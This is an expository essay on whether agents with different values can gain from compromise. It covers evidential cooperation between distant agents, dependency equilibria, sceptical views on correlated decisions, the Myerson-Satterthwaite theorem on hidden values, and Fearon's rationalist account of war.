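Oesterheld (2017) applies the same ideas on a much larger scale, arguing for cooperation between agents who never meet. In Treutlein's summary, pursuing one goal in one region may have diminishing returns, and agents may care about what happens in other regions. If so, they can all do better if each pursues a mixture of everyone's goals in its own region, much like the philanthropists with their clinics and parks.

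Agents who cannot affect each other cannot gain by avoiding war, so their gains must come from diminishing returns and from differences in ability or priorities. They must also care about what happens in distant places, because an agent that cares only about its own region gains nothing from partners elsewhere.

The argument would change what altruists should do locally. Someone who promotes their own moral values gains evidence that similar agents elsewhere are promoting theirs. Oesterheld concluded that some moral advocacy could be ineffective because these efforts might cancel each other out.

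The two halves of the argument are not equally well supported. The Alice and Bob example shows how a mixture of goals could benefit everyone. But trade also requires agents who make decisions very much as we do while wanting different things, and it is harder to know how many of them exist.

### When there is nothing to gain

If one agent likes every unit of something exactly as much as another dislikes it, and neither cares about anything else, then any change that helps one hurts the other. Even avoiding a fight would not benefit them both unless each also cared about what they would lose by fighting.

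Agents who are merely indifferent to each other's aims may also have nothing to trade. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort, which produces one point for whichever agent it serves. By default, each works for itself and gets one point. If one agent spends effort on the other, it loses as many points as the other gains, so neither can do better than the default without the other doing worse.

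#### Increasing returns

Increasing returns cause a different problem, because a split can be worse for both sides than a gamble. In Tomasik's quadratic case, half the matter produces only a quarter of the value. Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, gives a more ordinary example, in which two doctors disagree about how to treat a patient with heart problems. Every intermediate treatment is riskier than the ones the doctors prefer, but the patient will probably die if neither doctor gives way. It would be best for one of them to concede, perhaps in return for having the final say next time.

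These agents can still gain from deals that do not split the matter between them. Suppose two agents with quadratic values fight over an amount of matter M, and the fight destroys a tenth of it. The winner gets 0.9M, which is worth 0.81M², so each side's even chance of winning is worth about 0.41M². If they toss a coin for all of it instead, each side's chance is worth 0.5M².

An agent with increasing returns can do even better with a partner who is easy to satisfy. If the partner gets 90 per cent of what it wants from 1 per cent of the matter, the first agent can keep the other 99 per cent, which it values at about 0.98M². Both would much prefer this to an even chance of winning everything. Increasing returns are therefore mainly a problem when both sides have them and no one can enforce the result of a coin toss.

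#### Gains that run out quickly

Marginal charity ensures that an agent gives up very little to provide the first bit of help, but further help may require giving up much more. Treutlein points out that if the frontier curves sharply at the default, the best compromise is very close to the default and there is almost nothing to gain. For example, suppose each of two agents produces 1 point for itself by default and can give the other y points by giving up ky²/2 of its own. Each does best when both give 1/k, and each then gains 1/(2k). That gain is 0.5 points if k is 1 but only 0.005 points if k is 100, even though the marginal loss at y = 0 is zero in both cases.

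One of Hanson's commenters similarly worried that people can help only a little in this way before the sacrifice becomes noticeable. Someone replied in the same thread that people usually do little for each other anyway, beyond taking part in the same economy, so this help might not be small by comparison. That is a reasonable defence of marginal charity as advice, but it gives little support to the idea that compromise brings large gains, which depends on how much agents can do for each other before the sacrifice becomes large.

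### Values with linear returns

If diminishing returns were universal, most pairs of agents would probably have plenty to trade. Forethought expects enormous gains from trade between many moral views, but thinks two views are especially unlikely to gain much from trading with each other if both are linear in resources and non-discounting. Values are linear in resources if twice the resources produce twice the value, and non-discounting if a benefit counts for as much later as it does now. Agents with such values don't run out of good uses for their own resources, and they won't accept less in total to have it sooner.

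Agents with such views might still gain from what Forethought calls hybrid goods, which satisfy both views with the same resources. If one side wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they could create a society whose members are very happy and very wise.

The hybrid has to be fairly good by both standards. Suppose a unit of resources spent on one view's favorite use is worth 1 point to that view and nothing to the other, while a unit spent on the hybrid is worth h points to each. If each side moves one unit to the hybrid, it loses 1 − h on its own unit and gains h from the other's, so both gain only if h is more than one half. Forethought doubts that linear views will find hybrids this good, because each view's best use of resources is likely to be very specific.

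People with different values may agree about the next few improvements and still want very different things in the long run. For example, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfying preferences both have reason to cure diseases. But if technology let them fully pursue their ideals, the first group might want to fill the universe with minds in undifferentiated bliss, and the second might see little value in those minds because they would hardly want anything.

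Similar values can even make trade harder. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob (a different Bob) both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways, so each would probably gain more from trading with Claudia.

This exception matters more if linear values are common. Forethought thinks they are rare today but gives two reasons why they might spread. People might adopt them after reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI. People might also become rich enough to satisfy every want that has steeply diminishing returns, then spend the rest on whatever still seems worth having more of. A bargain that would satisfy them with few resources now might then no longer be enough. But linear values do not by themselves rule out trade. Agents who want different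 galaxies can still exchange them, just as the parties with different priorities could each give way on the issue they cared about less.

Forethought also warns that agents who can trade can make threats. Someone who is indifferent to animals might extract resources from someone who cares about them by threatening to mistreat them. Whether or not the victim gives in, they may end up worse off than if the person threatening them had never existed. Knowing each other's values helps people find effective threats as well as good deals.

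### Do deep values resist compromise?

Some philosophers think conflicts over principles or deep values are harder to settle than conflicts over interests, whatever the possible gains. Räikkä rejects three arguments for this view. On his account, people in a conflict of principles, such as whether to legalise euthanasia, must think that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. People in a conflict of interests can think this but need not. For example, Cecilia wants to go to church on Sunday mornings and Deborah wants to visit her sick mother, but they have no other time to see each other. Neither thinks the other ought to share her commitment, and they can agree to join each other sometimes.

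Theodore Benditt argued in 1979 that people can accept a rival's interest as a legitimate claim, but will not accommodate a principle they believe is false. Räikkä replies that people usually compromise because they expect to benefit, and that a concession on principle can bring large benefits, including moral ones. He adds that people often believe they are right about their interests too, as when someone selling a flat is sure the asking price is correct.

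In a 2010 paper on euthanasia, Søren Holm argues instead that people who "agree to disagree" will feel considerable unease because they still believe they have the better argument. Räikkä answers that conflicts of interest can be just as painful, as when someone has to sell a beloved house for less than they wanted. Others argue that compromising on principles threatens people's integrity and reputation. Räikkä points out that a businessperson who wants to be known as a tough negotiator also risks their reputation by giving way.

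These replies show that a conflict of principles does not have to be harder to settle, but such conflicts may still be harder to settle in practice. Räikkä treats this as an empirical question and doubts that much research exists on it, although psychologists have run experiments on "sacred values", which people are reluctant to trade for money.

The theory of gains from trade mostly supports Räikkä. Economists include moral and selfish preferences in a single ordering, as Ord notes, so unease and damage to reputation reduce the value of a deal. If a compromise brings someone ten points of benefit and twelve points of shame, they will refuse it, whether the shame comes from principle or pride.

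Absolute principles are harder to reconcile with this view. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong cannot concede a little on it, because even one killing violates the principle completely, so marginal charity does not help. But that person can still trade by conceding on something else. Victoria might think it absolutely wrong to eat meat and still pay Paul to give it up. None of Ord's examples requires anyone to break a rule they accept.

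## The view that agents who decide alike mostly share values

Alice and Bob could trade because each could count on the other to do their part. Agents who never meet cannot count on each other in this way, so an agent's only reason to compromise to further its own aims is that its choice is evidence about what others choose. Some sceptics accept that agents with different values could gain a great deal by helping each other, but expect almost no trade of this kind because they think the agents whose choices mirror one's own mostly want the same things already.

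### Why ordinary equilibria contain no cooperation

In the Bayesian Nash equilibrium of Treutlein's model, every type serves only its own values, because each agent treats the others' choices as fixed.

In his prisoner's dilemma with eleven agents and two equally likely types, an agent whose ten partners all cooperate gets 22 by cooperating and 23 by defecting. If the partners all defect, it gets 17 by cooperating and 18 by defecting. Defecting is always one unit better, so everyone defects and gets 18, although each would get 22 if everyone cooperated.

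Game theorists also use a concept called correlated equilibrium, in which a signal, such as a traffic light, coordinates what people do. This does not help in the dilemma, because each agent still considers whether it would gain by disobeying the signal while everyone else carried on as before, and it always would.

### Judging an action by what it implies

Treutlein therefore turns to dependency equilibria, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed in the 2000s. A joint belief assigns a probability to every combination of actions the agents might take. From it, an agent can work out how likely the others are to cooperate if it cooperates and if it defects. The agent then uses these conditional probabilities to calculate the expected utility of each action. The joint belief is a dependency equilibrium if every action with positive probability has at least as high an expected utility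 as any alternative.

If everyone is certain to cooperate, the definition doesn't determine what the others would do if one agent defected, because the conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Spohn solves this by using a sequence of beliefs that give every action positive probability and approach the belief in question.

In the dilemma with eleven agents, suppose that agents of the same type always act alike, and that either both types cooperate, with probability (r − 1)/r, or both defect, with probability 1/r. For any r above 1, an agent that cooperates can be sure that everyone else does too and expects 22, while an agent that defects can be sure that everyone else defects and expects 18. As r grows, the probability that everyone cooperates approaches 1, and cooperating remains the better choice. Universal cooperation is therefore a dependency equilibrium.

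The dilemma has other dependency equilibria. Suppose each agent believes that both types cooperate with probability 40 per cent, both defect with probability 40 per cent, and only one cooperates with probability 20 per cent, with each type equally likely to be the one that does. An agent that cooperates then believes the other type has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, so its expected payoff is 12 + 8 = 20. An agent that defects believes that chance is 20 per cent, so its expected payoff is 18 + 2 = 20. Both actions are equally good, so this belief is a dependency equilibrium.

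The argument depends on the agents' actions being correlated. If they are independent, an agent's own choice gives it no evidence about what the others will do, and Treutlein proves that the only dependency equilibria are then the Bayesian Nash equilibria. Spohn thought of the correlation as the result of earlier interactions between the agents. Distant agents have had none, so Treutlein attributes it to the similarity of their decision procedures. In the same way, two calculators that have never been near each other will both show 12 for 7 + 5, so anyone who sees the answer on one knows what the other will show.

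### Why almost any compromise qualifies

Spohn proved that in a two-player game, any outcome at least as good for both players as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extended the result to many agents with private types and to agents who choose from a continuous range of options, such as how much of a resource to give away.

The proof constructs a belief under which everyone is almost certain to follow the compromise. In the tiny share of cases that remain, whenever one agent departs from the compromise, the others do what they would have done in the selfish equilibrium. An agent with this belief therefore treats its own departure as evidence that the others have also abandoned the compromise. Since the compromise is at least as good for it as the selfish equilibrium, it has no reason to depart.

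This theorem is too general to predict what anyone will do, and Alice cannot use it to decide whether to give Bob anything, or how much. Every deal in which each spends between 1.25 and 2.5 units on Bob's aims is a dependency equilibrium. So is their first deal, which was not on the Pareto frontier. The default is one too, because every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium.

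Even outcomes that are worse for everyone than the selfish equilibrium can qualify, because Treutlein's general theorem allows other patterns of behaviour to replace that equilibrium in the proof. Suppose each of two agents can do nothing, burn $1 of its own money, or spend $1 to destroy $5 of the other's. If both act selfishly, both do nothing. But suppose each believes that if it burns a dollar, so will the other, and that if it does anything else, the other will destroy $5. Burning the dollar is then the best choice for both, and each ends up $1 poorer than if both had done nothing.

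The theorem shows that some belief would support a given compromise, but not whether anyone has grounds to hold that belief, as Treutlein acknowledges. He also points out that the definition requires all agents to hold the same belief about what the others will do, given their types. He considers this too restrictive unless something aligns their beliefs, such as repeated dealings or the ability to simulate each other.

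### The sceptics' case

Sceptics question whether agents with different values have reason to believe their choices are strongly correlated. DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL) should change what humans or early AI systems do, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences, in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. He later wrote that his scepticism "basically holds up", though he thought other topics deserved more attention.

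*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, by the forum writer Jim, argues for much the same conclusion at greater length. Jim wrote the post in 2023 and warned when he published it that it might no longer reflect his views and that DiGiovanni had made the case better. He accepts that, in theory, everyone should cooperate with their "analogs", distant agents whose decisions are evidence about their own. But he thinks this should change someone's priorities only if they have analogs with different values, can find out what those values are and how common each is, and can work out what to do about it.

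He takes the example of a woman who wants to devote her career to preventing suffering on a vast scale. Her analogs among distant agents must accept a compatible decision theory, since someone who considers only the effects of their actions will ignore the evidence those actions provide. They must also process information in much the same way as she does and have come across compatible evidence. Otherwise, they may not agree with her about whether their decisions are linked.

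Jim thinks these conditions are harder to meet than people realize. The woman might react differently to the same argument depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person making it. If two versions of her heard it on different days, their beliefs might no longer be linked. If slight differences can break the link between near-copies, an alien with a different history seems unlikely to have beliefs linked to hers.

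He compares this to the evolution of animals. Animals that look and behave alike usually do so because they share an ancestor. Unrelated species also evolve the same features, but much less often. Similarly, most agents who reason just as the woman does probably have origins like hers, and so are likely to have roughly her values.

Some analogs might still have different values from hers. But the woman cannot assume their values are typical of distant cooperators in general, because only particular histories lead an agent to reason as she does. To find out what values those histories produce, she would need simulations accurate enough to track every small influence on an agent's development. Jim concludes that if she guesses, she is more likely to end up a "sucker" who has given up her own goals for nothing than to gain from trade.

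He claims that most analogs share one's values and, separately, that the values of the rest are too hard to predict. Either claim would stop someone from changing their priorities, but only the first directly raises an agent's own-type belief. Both rest on analogies and intuitions about how minds work, since nobody can observe how distant agents decide.

### What similarity does to the weights

Treutlein's division of each type into agents who will cooperate and agents who will not gives us a way to measure how much the first claim matters. Let w(t'|t) be the chance that an agent of type t' is one whose decision is linked to one's own. In a large population, an agent of type t does at least as well under the compromise β as under the default α if

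Σ p(t'|t) w(t'|t) [u_{t',t}(β) − u_{t',t}(α)] ≥ p(t|t) w(t|t) [u_{t,t}(α) − u_{t,t}(β)]

where the sum runs over types other than t. This is the earlier test for gains, except that each type's probability is now multiplied by the chance that its members decide as one does.

Suppose two types are equally common, and an agent has a 0.9 chance of a link with an agent of its own type and a 0.1 chance with an agent of the other. The weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for its own type and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the other. Its own type has nine tenths of the total weight, so the agent should reason as if its own-type belief were 0.9, even though half of all agents have different values. This is above the limit of 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma, so neither type would gain from universal cooperation.

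The table below shows the effect of weaker links to the other type when the two types are equally common. The last column gives the smallest ratio of benefit to sacrifice at which both types break even if they exchange utility at a constant rate. In the dilemma, this ratio is 2.

| Chance of a link with own type | Chance of a link with other type | Equivalent own-type belief | Benefit needed per unit given up |
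|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 90 |

Two agents' decisions are linked only if one agent's choice about whether to compromise is evidence about the other's. An agent that would serve itself whatever others decided may well act like a selfish agent elsewhere, but neither's choice is evidence about the other's. Someone who shares all of one's values but has never thought about distant cooperation does not count on either side of the test.

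In a large population, only the ratio between the two chances matters. Replacing 0.9 and 0.45 with 0.0009 and 0.00045 still gives an equivalent own-type belief of 2/3. Jim's point that links are fragile therefore does little by itself to weaken the case for trade. Fragility would have to weaken links with other types more than links with an agent's own type, so his argument depends heavily on his analogy with evolution. If links were so rare that an agent expected only one or two analogs in total, its own sacrifice would matter again and make trade harder.

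Jim also suggests that the gains might still be large if there are enormously many analogs, even if very few have different values. A larger population would not help in the dilemma, because it multiplies the losses as well as the gains. But if returns diminish smoothly, agents can usually give a little help while losing almost nothing, so some small deal may still be worth making, and its benefits could add up across a vast number of agents.

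Treutlein assumes that unlinked agents act independently, though he does not consider this entirely realistic. A cooperator might believe that unlinked agents are more likely to act uncooperatively if it cooperates. The gains from compromise would then be smaller than the test suggests.

### Can agents decide alike and want different things?

Jim reads Oesterheld's 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation as assuming that the values of one's analogs represent those of everyone willing to cooperate in this way. This holds only if what makes two agents decide alike has little to do with what gives them their values. The assumption therefore contradicts the sceptics' premise that similar decisions and similar values tend to come from the same source.

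People can come to accept evidential decision theory, whatever their values, by thinking about two copies of a program in a prisoner's dilemma. Jim agrees that agents can share a decision theory without sharing values, but he objects that linking two agents' choices takes much more than a shared decision theory.

A shared origin may also be weaker evidence of shared values than Jim's analogy suggests. Ord's friends Victoria and Paul are both human and still disagree enough about morality to trade. If most of an agent's analogs come from civilisations much like its own, many of the disagreements within its own civilisation may also exist among them. The range of possible partners would be narrower than Oesterheld imagined, but own-type belief would not have to be close to 1.

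In the 2023 post *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden argues that the link between two agents need not depend on the details of their lives. When two agents face very different decisions, it is often unclear which of their actions correspond. Finnveden suggests that each could instead choose a general procedure for deciding, which is to look for a plan that covers everyone and recommend it only if each agent expects to do better by following it than by pursuing its own values. The plan should also be fair, efficient and easy for others to arrive at independently.

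The argument for adopting this procedure does not mention anyone's values or circumstances, so Finnveden thinks an agent's decision to adopt it could be good evidence that agents in very different situations will do the same. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of money. Each thinks that adopting the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to adopt it. If the plan is for Bob to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1 and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, or about 17 cents each.

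This reply only partly answers Jim's objection. Mood and upbringing have fewer ways to affect a more abstract choice, but agents still have to understand the argument and find it convincing. Finnveden also wonders how well the procedure would work if everyone were guessing wildly about what everyone else believed, and whether a rough attempt to follow it is evidence that more sophisticated agents will follow a better version.

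### How much stronger same-value links can be

Finnveden also accepts much of what the sceptics say about correlation and shows that trade is still possible. In one of his examples, Alice wants only paperclips and Bob wants only staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while Bob pays $6 for either. If either adopts the cooperative procedure, the other becomes only 10 percentage points more likely to adopt it.

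Alice and Bob could not reach a deal if they were the only two agents. Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, but neither expects their own choice to change the other's behaviour enough to make a deal worthwhile. Finnveden then adds vast numbers of paperclip makers in Alice's position and staple makers in Bob's. Each agent expects its choice to raise the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points for others who share its values and by 10 points for those with the other values.

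An agent's own sacrifice now matters little, so each side compares what it loses through its own kind with what it gains through the other. Suppose the two groups are equally large. Each paperclip maker can give up one paperclip to make six staples, and each staple maker can give up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. Per pair of agents, one from each group, a paperclip maker expects to gain 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 paperclips and lose 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A staple maker expects to gain 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 staples and lose 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Both expect a net gain, even though each has twice as much influence on its own kind as on the other.

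In general, if at least one side can adjust how much it gives at a constant rate of exchange, two large groups A and B can find a deal when

(c_AB × c_BA)/(c_AA × c_BB) × (g_A × g_B)/(l_A × l_B) > 1

Here c_AB is how much a member of A thinks its choice raises the probability that a given member of B cooperates, and c_AA is the same quantity for another member of A. Under the plan, each member of A gives up l_A so that B gains g_B, and each member of B gives up l_B so that A gains g_A. In the example, the first fraction is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25 and the second is 6, so their product is 1.5 and a deal exists.

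If the groups agree on how large each one is, their sizes cancel out, because a small group can give more per member.

Finnveden is fairly convinced that the first fraction will be below 1 in all reasonable situations, because agents usually have more influence over agents who resemble them. He considers one possible exception, an agent who accepts evidential decision theory and believes that few people do but many AI systems will. Such an agent might have more influence over the average AI system than over the average person. But those AI systems would then have correspondingly less influence over people than over each other, so he still expects the whole fraction to be below 1.

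His formula allows for agents being more correlated with their own kind, as the sceptics claim, but trade may still be possible because agents may be able to do a great deal for each other at little sacrifice. With the production costs in the example, both sides can gain as long as each has less than about 2.4 times as much influence on its own kind as on the other. If the ratio were nine to one, as with chances of 0.9 and 0.1, the first fraction would be 1/81, and the two sides' combined advantage in helping each other would have to be more than 81. In the example it is only 6. Whether DiGiovanni's "much more correlated" rules out trade depends on which of these cases is closer to the truth, and nobody has a good way to estimate the ratio.

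### Helping agents whose values are unknown

These replies do not address Jim's claim that an agent cannot find out what its analogs want. In a passage Jim quotes, Oesterheld concedes that people know too little about values elsewhere to say what ECL implies about mass surveillance or legalising marijuana, but he maintains that they know something about which values are common and how to serve them.

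To get round the problem in practice, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is an earlier name for ECL) recommends simple rules of thumb for cooperation. Ideally, all participants would maximise the same compromise between their values, but a detailed calculation would be too noisy and take too much effort. One such rule, mentioned by Finnveden, is to avoid actions that greatly harm other value systems whose supporters might plausibly be correlated with oneself.

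Rules like this are based on the idea that an agent can benefit its partners without knowing their values precisely. They are most convincing when an action would be bad according to many value systems. They help less with decisions that would be good according to some value systems and bad according to others, where Jim thinks a well-meaning guess could easily do more harm than good.

### Correlations that depend on who is reasoning

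The calculations so far assume that agents can discover how strongly their decisions are linked, but there may be no single correct answer. Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that have read each other's code but cannot predict each other's output. Alice notices that their code is similar in some ways and concludes that if she cooperates, Bob probably will too. Her estimate depends on which similarities she considers important, and Bob might reasonably choose different ones.

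Most factual disagreements can be settled by checking the answer, but Alice can't check her beliefs about the option she doesn't take. If she defects, she may learn what Bob did, but never whether she was right about what her cooperation would have implied. Two reasoners could therefore agree about all the mathematics they had ever checked and still disagree about how strongly they were correlated.

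This could prevent a deal that both would have welcomed. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment to cooperate with anyone who makes the same commitment. Her rules of thumb suggest that Bob would react badly, so she decides against it. Bob would in fact have joined her, and is surprised when she does nothing. Neither has made a prediction that turned out to be false, so neither learns anything that would help them next time.

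In the example of the paperclip and staple makers, suppose the staple makers think their influence on the paperclip makers is only 1 percentage point instead of 10. This change in one side's estimate alone lowers the product in Finnveden's formula from 1.5 to 0.15, making the deal impossible. His calculation requires both sides to know each other's estimates. He hopes cooperation could survive considerable variation, but expects that fair deals would then be harder to find.

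This is a problem for the sceptics too. If there is no fact about how strongly two agents' decisions are linked, an agent that sees itself as closely linked to agents with other values need not be mistaken. Jim assumes that such links are objective, but he thinks his conclusions would be the same if they were not.

Highly capable reasoners might still come to agree on what one program's choice implies about another's. The habits of thought that best predict ordinary mathematics may also settle most questions of this kind, and agents who had learned those habits would make similar estimates. But the number of such questions grows very quickly as the programs become more complex, and only a small share of the answers is ever tested.

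## The view that hidden values prevent trades both sides want

Agents who can meet and sign a binding contract do not have to guess how closely their decisions are linked, but each can still lie about its values. People who take the third view think the possibility of lying is enough to prevent many trades that would benefit both sides. Their main evidence is a theorem about the sale of a single object.

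### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A seller owns an object that is worth s to her and b to a buyer. If b is greater than s, both gain from a sale at any price in between. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) asked whether any rules of bargaining could ensure that the object changes hands whenever b is greater than s, and never otherwise. They proved that no rules can do this under the following conditions:

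- Each side knows its own value but only the odds of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the other.
- Each side's value can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so there may or may not be anything to gain.
- Participation is voluntary. Whatever its value, each side must expect to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away.
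- No outsider subsidises the deal.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and each extra unit of money is worth the same to them.

The revelation principle lets one proof cover haggling, sealed offers and every other procedure. Any procedure can be replaced by one in which both traders privately report their values to a mediator, who then makes the moves they would have made in the original game. A trader who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by playing the original game differently. The proof therefore only needs to consider rules under which each trader does best by being honest if the other is honest.

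The theorem depends on voluntary participation. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found rules that gave everyone reason to be honest, produced efficient outcomes and required no subsidy. But under those rules, some people who knew their own values would expect to lose by taking part.

### Why honesty is too expensive

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) explains the proof by starting with rules that make honesty the best policy. If the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. If the seller's value s is 0.2 and the buyer's value b is 0.7, the buyer pays 0.2, the seller receives 0.7, and each gains 0.5. The buyer cannot lower his price by understating his value, because the price depends only on the seller's report, and he might lose a sale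 he wanted. Likewise, the seller cannot raise the amount he receives by overstating his value, and he might also lose a sale he wanted.

These rules give each side the whole gain from the sale, but the sale creates that gain only once, so the mediator has to make up the missing 0.5. It could charge both traders a fee for taking part, but any trader who expects to gain less than the fee will stay away. The fee is therefore limited by the seller who values the object most and the buyer who values it least, because they expect to gain the least.

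Switching to other efficient rules that keep both sides honest does not avoid the shortfall, because any such rules give each trader the same expected gain as these, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. The table below shows the mediator's finances for different ranges of the buyer's value when the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| Buyer's range | Average gain from efficient trade | Most the mediator can charge in fees | Shortfall |
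|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, the shortfall is exactly 1/6, equal to the entire average gain. The mediator cannot charge anything, because a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0 expect to gain nothing. In the last case, the ranges no longer overlap, so everyone knows that a sale is worthwhile, and a fixed price of 1 suits every possible pair.

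The theorem therefore applies when the traders are unsure whether there is anything to gain from trading. If they knew each other's values but not each other's patience, they could agree on a price between the two values.

### How much the traders can still gain

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a procedure in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

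Suppose the seller's value s and the buyer's value b are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seller who raises her asking price slightly gains half of the increase if the sale still goes through. But if the buyer's offer was only just high enough, she loses the sale and everything she would have made on it. The buyer faces a similar trade-off, and in one equilibrium the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2b/3 + 1/12. Every seller with a chance of a sale (s below 3/4) then asks for more than her value, and every buyer with a chance of one (b above 1/4) offers less than his.

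A sale takes place only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though both could have gained. If the buyer's value is 0.9, he offers about 0.68 and they trade at about 0.57.

Let d be the amount by which b exceeds s. Its probability density is 1 − d for d between 0 and 1. If every beneficial sale went ahead, the average gain would be the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Counting only sales where d is at least 1/4 gives 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the full gain. The traders miss 7/16 of all beneficial sales but lose only about 16 per cent of the gain, because the sales they miss are the least valuable ones.

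Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules can do better in this case. To keep a buyer with value b and a seller with value s honest, the rules must leave the buyer a share of the gain that averages 1 − b per sale, and the seller a share that averages s. The rules can work without a subsidy only if b − s is at least (1 − b) + s on average across all sales, which requires an average difference between the values of at least 1/2. If every beneficial sale went ahead, the average difference would be only 1/3. Excluding sales where the values differ by less than 1/4 raises it to exactly 1/2.

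Other procedures lose more.

| Procedure | When a sale takes place | Average gain | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy | b > s | 1/6 | 100% |
| Sealed offers, in the equilibrium above | b − s ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | s ≤ 1/2 ≤ b | 1/8 | 75% |
| Seller names a final price | b ≥ (1 + s)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximises its own profit | b − s ≥ 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

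The broker also keeps half of the gain that remains. For other distributions, McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that even when hidden values block some trades, at least half of the full gain can still be achieved if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The 84 per cent figure depends on the traders being able to walk away for good. Ausubel and colleagues point out that, with probability 7/32, the sealed offers reveal a gain between 0 and 1/4. Both sides then know that a sale would benefit them, but the rules forbid it. If they expected to renegotiate, they would have reason to change their initial offers.

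The theorem also applies to bargaining over many rounds. If both sides discount the future at the same rate, a delayed sale is equivalent to a less likely one. Delay can also convey information, since a buyer who keeps refusing offers probably places a low value on the good. This is one explanation for strikes and long lawsuits, in which both sides would have been better off with the same settlement at the start.

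### From prices to values

The same reasoning applies when the thing for sale is a concession. For Ord's friends Victoria and Paul, let s be the smallest yearly donation to fight poverty for which Paul would give up meat, and b the largest that Victoria would make. Suppose each thinks the other's figure could be anything from $0 to $1,000. If s is $300 and b is $500, Paul asks for $450, Victoria offers about $417, and Paul goes on eating meat. They would have made a deal if Paul had honestly asked for $300, but exaggerating works out better for him on average across the amounts Victoria might be willing to pay.

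Friends usually know more about each other's values than this view assumes. If both know that Paul would accept $200 and that Victoria would give at least $300, they can settle on $250 without discussing their exact limits. The small favours of Hanson's marginal charity are often like this. If each side knows that the other values such a favour, they can exchange favours on fixed terms. Hidden values are a greater obstacle to large concessions, where neither side can be sure that the benefit exceeds the sacrifice.

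Exaggeration can also hide a possible trade. In the earlier example, two parties care most about different issues. Each wants compensation for giving way on the issue it hardly cares about, so each might claim to care equally about both. If they believe each other, they will see nothing to trade, and they may meet halfway on both issues instead of each getting its way on the one it cares about most.

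The theorem assumes that each unit of payment has a constant value to each side, so it does not cover every exchange of this kind. Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* and found that fully efficient trade is possible if utilities do not respond too strongly to private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion, or a large enough effect of wealth on what people will pay, can also make it possible. Compromises between value systems often involve diminishing returns, as Bob's did, so the theorem alone cannot show that private values make these compromises inefficient.

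#### Hidden abilities

Hidden abilities can prevent more beneficial trades than hidden values can. Ausubel and colleagues discuss a model, based on George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which the seller's private knowledge also affects what the object is worth to the buyer. Suppose the object is worth s to the seller and 1.5s to the buyer, where s is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both know that any sale would create a gain.

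Suppose a seller's value for an object is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the object is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, who doesn't know the seller's value. At any price p up to 1, only sellers whose value is below p will sell. Their average value is p/2, so the object is worth 0.75p to the buyer on average, which is less than he would pay. No trading rules that both sides would voluntarily accept lead to any sales. For all sales to go ahead, the object would have to be worth at least twice as much to the buyer as to the seller.

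Uncertainty about staff ability could also prevent two charities from exchanging staff. The charity whose staff achieve less gives up less by lending them, so it is more willing to propose an exchange. If the other charity cannot judge the ability of the staff on offer, it may suspect they are weak and refuse an exchange that would have helped both.

### Why countries fight when both would prefer to settle

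Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a similar puzzle. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 1 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.4 to each country, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

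Fearon argues that an explanation of war must show why leaders cannot find a settlement. The lack of a world government to prevent war, or leaders' expectation that they will gain from fighting, is not enough. He thinks there are two main reasons. Leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, which they may misrepresent to get better terms. They may also be unable to commit to a settlement. For example, a declining power may attack now because nothing will enforce a rising rival's promise not to exploit its future strength.

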